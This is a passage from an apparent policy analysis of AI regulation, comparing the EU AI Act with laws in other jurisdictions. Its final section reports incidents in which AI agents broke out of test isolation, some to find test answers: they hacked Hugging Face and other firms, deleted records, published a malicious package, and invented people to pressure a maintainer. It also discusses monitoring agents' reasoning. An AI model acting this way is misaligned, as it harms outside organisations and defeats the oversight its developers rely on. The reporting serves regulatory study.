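| Laboratory without sales | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Start-up with a dangerous model | No | No | No | No | No |
| Retailer | No | No | Yes | No | No |

SB 53's combination misses both of the large developers because each fails one of its two tests. Anthropic's combination covers both by lowering the compute threshold and accepting either revenue or research spending as the financial test. A spending test alone also covers both and is simpler, but it would treat a company that spends $1 billion on unsuccessful research the same as one at the frontier. A compute threshold at least requires a sizeable model. No trigger in the table covers the start-up.

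To help determine which trigger best tracks risk, a regulator could run the same tests for dangerous abilities on every significant model released over two years, then work out which models and companies each trigger would have covered on the day of release. It could count the dangerous models each trigger would have missed and the harmless ones it would have included, and compare the results with records of serious incidents. Developers would first have to disclose their training compute and research spending to the regulator, including for models below the current thresholds.

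The case for a spending trigger would be strong if companies that spend billions kept producing dangerous models trained with less than 10^26 operations. A short delay between the first model with a dangerous ability and an equally dangerous one from a company below the spending line would weaken that case most. A law on the largest developers would give everyone else time to prepare if the delay were two years, but very little if it were two months.

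## The EU AI Act's two layers and how they connect

The EU AI Act regulates both models and uses. Developers of general-purpose models have one set of duties, and firms that build or use AI systems for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, have another.

The argument for two layers is that model developers and the firms that use their models can each do things the other cannot. An employer cannot retrain the model in its screening tool, and the model's developer does not know what a warehouse job requires. The two layers also address different risks. Rules for a list of sensitive uses would not cover an intruder using a model to attack a company's network, and a model that passes every test for dangerous abilities may still rank job applicants unfairly.

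According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the original draft followed the method of product safety law, and lawmakers added the model rules during the negotiations. The two layers therefore rest on different concepts, and many of the Act's difficulties arise where they connect.

### The model layer

Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Article 53 of the Act requires developers of such models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to firms that build on the models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of some open-weight models are exempt from the first two requirements.

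Developers of the most capable models have further duties because the Act treats those models as a source of systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread through products built on them. A model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so Article 51 presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will.

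The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that, exceptionally, the model's characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. A company whose large training run had produced a mediocre model might argue this. The Commission can accept or reject the argument, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. California's SB 53 gives regulators no equivalent power. If a developer reached the frontier with 8 × 10^24 operations, it would escape California's law entirely, but the Commission could still bring its model under the stricter European duties.

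Those duties, set out in Article 55, require providers to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, but a voluntary Code of Practice, drawn up with the help of the Commission's AI Office, provides more.

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a developer that follows the Code must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks that the model's capabilities suggest. It tests the model with tools attached and as an agent working towards a goal over many steps. Then it decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in its own assessment. If the risk is too high, the developer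 must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again. Under SB 53, by contrast, each developer decides in its own framework whether a bad result should stop a release.

According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", meaning an assumption by regulators that a developer has met its legal duties. This contradicts Gardhouse and colleagues, who write that following the Code gives a developer that presumption. Developers may still rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but signing it does not shift the burden of proof to the Commission.

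### The use layer

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or the product itself, and EU law requires an outside body to check that product. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement.

Intended purpose means the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. It determines the system's classification before anyone has used the system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) state that human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose is on the list of high-risk uses. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter reviews every ranking.

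The Act exempts systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has already chosen. A similar tool that chooses the qualifications itself is high-risk, because an unnecessary requirement can shut people out of a job. Sorting degrees into standard categories can also count as preparatory, but scoring candidates cannot.

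The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training and test data, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Before selling it, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements, and enter the system in an EU database. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor, so the vendor of a hiring tool does its own assessment. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

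The employer, as deployer, has lighter duties. It must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and make sure any data it supplies suits the purpose. It must also watch for problems and report them to the vendor, keep the tool's logs for at least six months, and tell its workers and the applicants that it is using the tool. Public bodies must also assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it, but most private employers need not.

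### How a customer becomes a provider

Customers often alter the software they buy, and the Act has a rule for moving the provider's duties to them. Under the amended text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, another firm becomes the provider if it does any of three things:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system;
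- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system. It must still help the new provider by supplying documentation, disclosing known failures and giving access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. The EU's amending regulation allows fines for withholding required help.

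A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system then needs a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) works through several changes to a hiring tool, and the table draws on these examples.

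| Step | Who is responsible | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it | Developer | It is the provider of the model |
| A vendor builds a résumé-screening tool on the model | Vendor | It is the provider of a high-risk system |
| An employer uses the tool as sold | Employer for its use, vendor for the tool | The employer is a deployer |
| A recruitment agency sells the tool under its own name | Agency | Rebranding, though a contract can allocate the duties differently |
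| The employer adds video analysis and starts ranking its own staff for promotion | Probably the employer | Substantial modification |
| The employer lowers the cut-off score in the tool's settings | Vendor, if its assessment foresaw the change; otherwise perhaps the employer | The effect on compliance is uncertain |
| The vendor replaces the model with a newer one | Vendor | It remains the provider but may need a new assessment |
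| The employer asks a general chatbot to rank applicants | The chatbot's provider or the employer | It depends on how the provider presents the chatbot |

The vendor writes the original assessment, and as Schnurr observes, how much it covers is a strategic choice. If the vendor assesses the tool for a wide range of cut-off scores and jobs, it stays responsible when customers use that range. Assessing only one setting for one kind of job takes less work at the start but leaves more of the risk of reassessment with customers. An employer would do well to ask what the assessment covers before buying the tool.

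Small changes can also add up. An employer might retrain its tool every year on the latest twelve months of applications, and each round might slightly change the gap between men's and women's results. If the vendor planned for this retraining and assessed its limits, the changes are not a substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates amounts to a major one, though he notes that this would add to the cost of compliance.

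### An employer who asks a chatbot

Suppose a recruiter pastes fifty résumés into a general chatbot and asks it for the best ten. Ranking applicants is plainly on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but nobody has built or sold a hiring tool.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the answer depends first on how the company offering the chatbot presents it. If the company presents the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the chatbot counts as high-risk. The company then has the provider's duties, and the employer is a deployer. A line in the terms of service excluding high-risk uses is not enough to avoid this if the company's advertising promotes the product for recruitment. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that many providers advertise general-purpose products for human resources work, and thinks the Commission's test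 may be hard to meet.

If the company has clearly excluded hiring in all its materials, the chatbot is not high-risk when it reaches the employer. The recruiter's request may then change the chatbot's purpose, which would make the employer the provider. The employer would have to carry out a conformity assessment of a product whose training data it has never seen. The chatbot company would not have to help, because the exclusion also removes its duty to cooperate. Few employers could meet these requirements, so in practice the Act would come close to prohibiting employers from using such a chatbot to rank applicants.

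That may be sensible, since the company never designed the chatbot for hiring. But it gives every chatbot company a reason to formally exclude sensitive uses while knowing that customers will continue them, and it puts the heaviest duties on the party that knows least about the technology. The Commission insists that exclusions be consistent across all materials, which limits this tactic but doesn't end it.

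It is also unclear how much a recruiter must do to change a chatbot's purpose. Schnurr asks about staff who rank candidates themselves but use a chatbot to summarise résumés or compare candidates' skills. Shortening a résumé looks preparatory, but describing one candidate as stronger looks much more like an evaluation. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. A company with 500 office workers could become the provider of a high-risk system because one recruiter used a chatbot to compare candidates. His paper is part of a Centre on Regulation in Europe series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, but the difficulty he identifies is real. The draft guidelines are not binding, and the Commission was preparing separate ones on Article 25 when it published them.

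### The line between a model and a system

The two layers need a boundary, but the Act doesn't draw a clear one. It defines an AI system and a general-purpose AI model, but doesn't define a model in general. Sun and colleagues counted 83 definitions of an AI system or a similar term in the documents they reviewed, but only 43 of an AI model. Most regulatory definitions derive from work by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and keep its ambiguities.

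Two earlier disputes show why this matters. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over how OpenAI had collected and used personal data to train the underlying model. OpenAI restored the service after adding more disclosures. The disclosures changed the system, but the personal data may have remained embedded in the model. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, argued that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of faces. If a regulator accepted this distinction, a company could defend each part of a product by pointing to the other. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that differences in privacy law mainly determined where Clearview could continue operating.

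One proposal defines a model as its trained parameters and architecture, which would settle many cases. A vendor that rewrites the instructions sent to a model or filters its answers would change only the system, while one that fine-tunes the parameters would change the model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* says the vendor becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

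The proposal is harder to apply to what developers sell. A vendor that connects its hiring tool to a developer's servers may receive the output of a model to which the developer has added hidden instructions and safety filters. The developer's duties depend on whether the vendor has bought a model or a system. If it is a model, Article 25 requires a written agreement on the information and assistance the vendor needs, even if the developer forbids high-risk uses. If it is a system and the vendor has changed its purpose, the developer can avoid the separate duty to cooperate by excluding high-risk uses in advance. Schnurr finds it unclear whether a developer that has done so might still owe help as a supplier. The amended Article 25 strengthens the vendor's position by naming AI models among the supplies that need a written agreement, but it does not settle how the two provisions interact.

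The boundary also affects which regulator acts. If the same company or corporate group makes both the model and the system, the amending regulation makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising the provider, except in cases such as critical infrastructure and products under EU safety law. The AI Office can then investigate a biased hiring tool without first deciding whether the fault lies in the model or in the software around it. If an independent vendor builds the same tool on the same model, a national authority supervises the tool while the Commission supervises the model. The two regulators would have to agree on where the bias came from before either could order the right firm to fix it.

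### Agents assembled from several firms' parts

Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but an agent is high-risk only if its intended purpose is. An agent's intended purpose may be as broad as helping with office work. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on three assumptions that hold less well for agents: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterward, and that each firm in the value chain has a distinct role.

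In one experiment, Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in the company's office. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock, but lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. Results in that office improved substantially with newer models and better oversight tools. But at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same improved system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. An assessment in Anthropic's office would have been a poor predictor of how the system performed at the Journal. The Act's accuracy requirement is also hard to apply to such work, because there is often no single correct answer to measure an agent against.

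To address one problem that agents create, the Commission's draft guidelines treat linked components as a single system if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the rules by dividing a hiring tool into separate agents for reading résumés, extracting skills and sorting the results.

The guidelines are less helpful when nobody intended the purpose. Suppose an employer combines one firm's model with another firm's agent software, connects them to its email, and asks the agent to clear the personnel department's inbox. The agent finds 200 job applications, scores them and sends rejections to the lower-scoring half. The employer never asked for a ranking, the software firm sold a general office assistant, and the developer sold a model. Schnurr considers the rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to such cases, because the new purpose comes from the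 agent's own behaviour rather than from anyone's decision to use it for hiring.

One reasonable solution would make the software firm responsible for blocking listed uses it could foresee, and the employer responsible for the files and powers it gives the agent. Guidelines could encourage this division, but Article 25 is written for cases where somebody modifies the purpose, and only a court or a further amendment could reliably extend it to an agent that modifies the purpose unprompted.

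Systems that each work as intended can cause a similar problem when combined. Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital that uses AI from four vendors. One system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward. The first vendor updates its model with data from more recent patients. The update needs no new assessment because it stays within limits the vendor declared in advance. The estimates become more accurate for elderly patients, but the unchanged alarm system was calibrated to the earlier estimates and may now respond too late when a patient's condition worsens.

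Gardhouse and colleagues call this a problem of many hands and argue that disclosure duties do not solve it. Every vendor in the hospital could disclose everything it knows without any of them knowing about the late alarm. Somebody would have to test the systems together after each update. The hospital is the obvious candidate, but the Act requires a deployer to monitor the systems it uses, not to validate how they work together. According to Schnurr, the Act also does not appear to require a firm that modifies a system to tell the original provider.

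### The model rules without the high-risk rules

The Commission has been able to enforce the model duties since 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on the same day for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The amending regulation postponed them until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. According to its preamble, technical standards, guidance and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were all late, and keeping to the original timetable would have raised costs without justification.

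The postponement includes Article 25, because it is in the same part of the Act as the duties of providers and deployers. For now, an employer does not take on a provider's duties by rebranding or rebuilding a hiring tool, or by asking a chatbot to rank applicants.

Some rules on uses already apply. The Act's prohibitions began in February 2025, and bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent followed on 2 December 2026. The law firm COBALT notes that transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content, have applied since August despite the postponement. None of these rules requires a vendor to test a hiring tool for bias.

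For sixteen months, then, the EU's AI-specific rules on hiring come close to a model-only regime. A model developer must give the vendor information about the model, but the vendor does not yet have to use it in a conformity assessment. The Commission could try to treat widespread bias in a leading model as a systemic risk, since the definition includes effects on fundamental rights. It could not use that power against a vendor's ranking method or most small models. In the hiring test by Gao, Jiang and Yan, the largest gap between Black and white names came from a small model, probably trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. General equality and data protection law still protects applicants, but they usually have to discover the unfair treatment first.

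The delay matters much less in the case of the intruder who uses a model to attack a network. The high-risk rules would have done little to prevent that attack, and the developer's duties to assess and reduce the risk are already enforceable.

The Commission will also learn less about how models perform in products. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, but the rules that classify a hiring tool as high-risk have been postponed. A model developer may hear about failures from its customers, and it must report serious incidents involving a model with systemic risk. But if a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants because of how its résumé parser and ranking formula interact with the model, the vendor may be the only firm with the evidence, and it does not yet have to give it to a regulator.

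Some hiring tools may stay outside the high-risk rules after December 2027, because the rules will apply to a tool already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date. A vendor that lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without a conformity assessment, although tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements, including ones that would make a tool fairer. Vendors that replace their underlying models every few months will struggle to keep the exemption, unless regulators decide that changing the model does not significantly change the design.

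## How other jurisdictions divide duties

Other governments also divide duties between the firms that make AI and the firms that use it, but few divide them as the EU does. China's rules on generative AI apply once a company offers a service to the public. South Korea's law protects employers that buy hiring tools, and the United States may divide AI regulation between Congress and the states.

### China's rules for public services

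*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), a study of South Korea's AI law, counts China among the countries that regulate particular applications of AI. Chinese regulators have issued separate rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content.

China's rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures, took effect in August 2023. They apply to providers of services that generate text, images, audio, video or similar content for the public in mainland China. A developer that sells access to its model through a programming interface also counts as a provider. Providers must train on data from lawful sources and take responsibility for the content their services generate. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of the algorithm with the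 authorities.

Article 2 excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could train a model with 10^27 operations, use it only for its own research, and have no duties under these measures. California's SB 53, by contrast, also covers risks from internal use.

In China, what a company does with a model determines whether the rules apply, but some of the duties concern how the developer made the model. A company that opens its research model to the public becomes responsible for training data it may have collected years earlier.

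### Who has to protect the job applicant

Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 covered systems that make important decisions about people, or play a substantial part in them, in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. The size of the underlying model made no difference. The Act gave separate duties to developers and deployers:

- The developer of such a system had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination, and to tell its customers about the system's purpose, limits and training data.
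- The deployer had to manage the risks, assess the system's impact and tell people it was using the system. It also had to give anyone it turned down an explanation and a chance to appeal.

Under Colorado's AI Act, the vendor of a résumé-screening tool would have had the developer's duties, and the employer would have had the deployer's. Both sets of duties were meant to protect the applicant. The legislature postponed the Act from February to June 2026, and Colorado has since replaced it with another statute.

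South Korea's AI Framework Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also lists sensitive uses that make a system "high-impact". In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the list includes hiring, loan assessments, medical devices, drinking water and the assessment of schoolchildren.

The Act places duties on "AI business operators", which are firms that develop and provide AI and firms that offer products or services built on a developer's AI. An operator that provides high-impact AI must have plans for managing risks, explaining results and protecting users. It must also assign people to oversee the system and keep records. The Act defines "users" as those who receive the product or service, and gives them no duties.

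An employer using a hiring tool could be either an operator or a user. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, treats such employers as users because it worried about burdening every industry that adopts AI. Park illustrates the consequences with a hiring tool that one firm develops, another resells, and a third uses to assess an applicant. In the EU, the developer and the hiring company both have duties that protect the applicant, whereas in South Korea the developer and the reseller have duties that protect the hiring company. Under the South Korean Act, the applicant benefits directly only from an assessment of the tool's impact on fundamental rights, which operators must merely "endeavor" to carry out.

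Park considers this a mistake, since the hiring company often has a lot of control over the tool and can protect itself by contract. "AI does not read contracts to decide whom to affect," Park writes. South Korea's presidential council on AI has called for amendments to the Act, but its plan drew on a draft from a group that Park chaired, so its support is not independent. The Act's text does support the basic complaint, because the protection plan it requires is for users.

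The ministry also narrowed the list of sensitive uses. Its guideline covers only fully automated hiring, so a tool whose rankings a recruiter reviews would generally fall outside the high-impact rules, though it would be high-risk in the EU. The ministry has acknowledged that hardly any current uses qualify as high-impact apart from highly automated self-driving cars. South Korea's use-level rules resemble the EU's on paper, but for now they impose very few obligations on most firms that sell hiring tools and none on employers.

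Operators must also tell users when a product runs on generative AI and label what it produces, whatever the product is for. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide from a Korean law firm, they are exempt when they use the AI only for their own internal business. China has a similar exclusion.

### Duties at the frontier

South Korea also has a model-level rule. Article 32 of the Act requires operators to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of a very powerful system, to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and to send the results to the ministry. The ministry assigns these duties to developers. A system is covered only if it meets three conditions at once:

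- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- its risks could have a broad and significant effect on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The EU presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations. South Korea's rule requires ten times as much compute, and the other two conditions must also hold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be subject to the EU's strictest duties but none of South Korea's safety duties. Article 32 would not cover the Claude models that Anthropic trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and SB 53 does not cover them either.

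When Park wrote, no Korean model had reached the threshold, and estimates suggested that only a few American ones had. The rule therefore applies mainly to foreign developers, and South Korea can enforce it less easily against them than against its own. A foreign operator must appoint a local representative if it is large enough, for example if it has yearly revenue of at least 1 trillion won or averages at least a million Korean users a day. The representative helps the operator submit its safety results. South Korea's statute thus uses all three kinds of trigger: compute for safety duties, a list of uses for high-impact duties, and company size for the duty to appoint a representative.

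Australia intends to regulate frontier companies without first passing a general AI law. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory standards and a new regulator, after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government health data portal. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, lists six duties. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls while developing and deploying models;
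- identify and manage serious risks;
- submit their models to independent evaluation;
- notify the government quickly of significant incidents;
- publish their safety and security frameworks;
- update their practices as standards change.

Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the government accepted a review's recommendation to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches.

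It is still unclear exactly which companies the duties would cover. The government defines frontier companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). A bill could specify this with a compute threshold, a spending test or a list of companies. EconoTimes reported that the government had set no date for the bill, while Mills expects it in early 2027.

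Firms that only use AI remain subject to Australia's consumer, privacy and workplace safety laws but are not the main target of its AI plans. From 10 December 2026, they must also disclose in their privacy policies when they use largely automated processes for decisions that significantly affect people. Australia's Attorney-General's Department describes further plans, including a "Digital Duty of Care" that would require AI companies to design for safety and deal with potential harm in advance. An Australian employer with a screening tool would therefore have a duty to disclose, but no duties comparable to the EU's to monitor the tool and oversee its use.

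Japan relies on guidance. Its 2025 AI law promotes research and use, and Park describes it as a soft-law approach that avoids penalties. Under the government's guidelines for business, developers should take care over training data and testing, providers should build AI into products safely and explain its proper use, and business users should keep to that use. This division is close to the EU's distinction between model makers, system makers and deployers, except that ignoring the Japanese guidelines is not illegal.

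### Congress and the states

In the United States, the debate over whether to regulate AI models or their uses has partly become a debate over which level of government should regulate each. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026, before formally introducing it. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would override, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people use or deploy models.

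In exchange, federal law would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish frameworks explaining how they judge catastrophic risk, protect unreleased parameters, respond to incidents and manage the risks of internal use. The revenue figure and the definition of catastrophic risk closely follow the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The penalties would be heavier than under those laws, at up to $1 million a day.

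A state could therefore still require employers to audit their hiring tools, but California could no longer enforce AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A document from Trahan's office says that the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal standards.

The line between regulating development and regulating use is not always clear. According to the same document, the draft would override part of California's SB 942, on marking AI-generated content, but not the rest. Colorado's 2024 Act would have raised a similar difficulty, because it regulated a use but gave duties to developers. A court might have had to decide whether a duty to guard a hiring system against discrimination regulates the system's use or the development of the model inside it. States that wanted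 to be sure the draft would not override their laws would have to place the duties on employers, even where the vendor or the model's developer could fix the problem more cheaply.

Brad Carson, the president of ARI, objected that the draft would turn the minimum the states now set into a maximum. Replacing the state duties on the largest developers would reduce protection only slightly at first, because the federal duties are similar. The main loss would be that states could not add to those duties for three years, which is a long time in this field. The draft would still leave states more power than the White House's framework, which would also limit their power to regulate uses.

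The Senate negotiators' plan that Stan reported in September would require more of developers than the House draft, which relies mostly on developers' own frameworks. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, similar to the duty of reasonable care that California dropped after SB 1047. The law would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and a company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. By mid-September the senators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

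| Law or proposal | Who has duties | Trigger | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures | Providers of generative AI services | Offering the service to the public in mainland China | Lawful training data; responsibility for content; security assessment for influential services | In force since August 2023 |
| South Korea, high-impact AI | Firms that develop AI or build it into products | Listed uses, such as fully automated hiring | Risk, explanation and user-protection plans; human oversight; records | In force since January 2026, with at least a year's grace on most investigations and fines |
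| South Korea, safety duties | Developers | 10^26 operations, state-of-the-art technology and broad risk | Assess and reduce risks; monitor accidents; report to the ministry | Same |
| Japan, business guidelines | Developers, providers and business users | Developing, providing or using AI in business | Voluntary good practice for each role | Guidance |
| Colorado, 2024 Act | Developers and deployers | Important decisions about people | Reasonable care and documentation; impact assessment, notice and appeal | Replaced |
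| Australia, planned standards | Frontier companies | Developing the most advanced models and operating in Australia | Six safety and security duties | Announced November 2026 |
| US House draft | Large frontier developers | Revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework for catastrophic risk | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| US Senate plan | Developers | Most advanced capabilities | Design to prevent catastrophic risks; the government could block a release | Under negotiation in September 2026 |

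### How many places regulate models as such

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) looks for rules on general-purpose AI in places that host no frontier developer but still influence how people use and regulate the technology. The sample is the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. It excludes the United States and China.

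The researchers read laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They recorded every provision on any of four subjects: assessing large-scale risks; evaluating models and systems; prohibiting uses or capabilities and detecting breaches; and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing, and asked outside experts to check the results for each jurisdiction.

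Of the 382 provisions in 101 documents, 85 (22%) were in binding law. The EU had 26 of these binding provisions and Brazil had 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions had none. Only the EU and South Korea made a duty depend on a property of the model itself.

Elsewhere, binding rules mostly apply to people who use AI or distribute its output. The United Kingdom has twelve binding provisions, all in its laws on online safety and on crime and policing, and none imposes a duty on developers of general-purpose models. Brazil's binding provisions include rules for courts that adopt AI and for people who distribute synthetic campaign material. Of the 127 prohibitions in the survey, 90 concern a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome.

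This is partly because a government without a frontier developer on its territory can more easily regulate the bank, court or online platform that uses a model than the company that trained it. Some of these governments want to regulate providers as well. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would legally require providers to assess or evaluate their systems, though none had passed when the survey closed.

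Schwab and colleagues state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on a model's developer to evaluate it, but in their detailed findings they count Article 30 of South Korea's Act as such a duty. This inconsistency does not affect the count of two, which is based on South Korea's compute threshold. They also chose their sample by judgment and caution against generalising from it. They built their categories partly from the EU's Act, which helps explain why the EU appears to have the most complete rules.

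Counting binding laws can also understate what a government gets companies to do. The survey lists none for Japan, but the country's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to document their testing, with checks before release and after a major update to the model. One Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The purchasing rules bind only firms that sell to the government, but those firms might find them harder to ignore than a law with a small fine.

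Australia may soon become the third jurisdiction in the survey, after the EU and South Korea, to regulate models as such. It will do so if it defines frontier companies by the compute or abilities of their models, but not if it uses revenue or research spending instead. Even under a revenue or spending definition, its duties on developers could be stricter than South Korea's.

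## Risks that rules on uses do not reach

Australia's planned law on frontier developers followed an incident that a list of sensitive uses would probably not have covered. In June 2026, an OpenAI model researching the cost of public healthcare entered parts of a Medicare statistics portal that the government says were not public. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI says the model reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server, a claim investigators had not confirmed by late September. Both say there is no evidence that the model reached patients' records.

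Looking up healthcare costs is an ordinary task that isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses. Supporters of model-level rules argue that several serious risks likewise arise outside any regulated use. They point to harm during training and testing, a developer's use of its own models, model theft, tendencies that a deployer cannot detect, and misuse by people who ignore rules.

### Tests that reached real targets

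In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents that should have worked in isolation got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to their test. They obtained some private data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the intrusion.

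The agents were stuck on very hard problems. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's infrastructure.

No customer was involved, so only OpenAI could have prevented the attack. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. US Representative Greg Casar wrote in a follow-up letter to OpenAI that its security systems also flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the company allowed testing to continue each time. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

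Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records.

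Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. That search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic discovered only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident in late July. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so this was not an escape. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions, most of them in one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

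That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI warns against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude it could not solve the exercise within the intended limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

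Rules on hiring, lending or medical devices would not have applied to any of these tests. But each test had an operator that could have prevented the harm by restricting internet access and watching the agents as they worked. AISI has since adopted both measures. A legislature could regulate this use by requiring the same measures of anyone who runs such tests.

### Models at work inside the company

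Besides testing an unreleased model, a developer may use it internally to write code, run experiments or help train the next model. Use-level laws place most of their duties on the seller of a product and the organisation that adopts it. With internal deployment, there may be no sale and no outside customer to notice a problem.

A model used inside a company can also have fewer safeguards than the public version. OpenAI ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach without the safeguards of its public products. It later found that the instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT can cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in such tests by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had a system that monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not use the system on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the system would have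 alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

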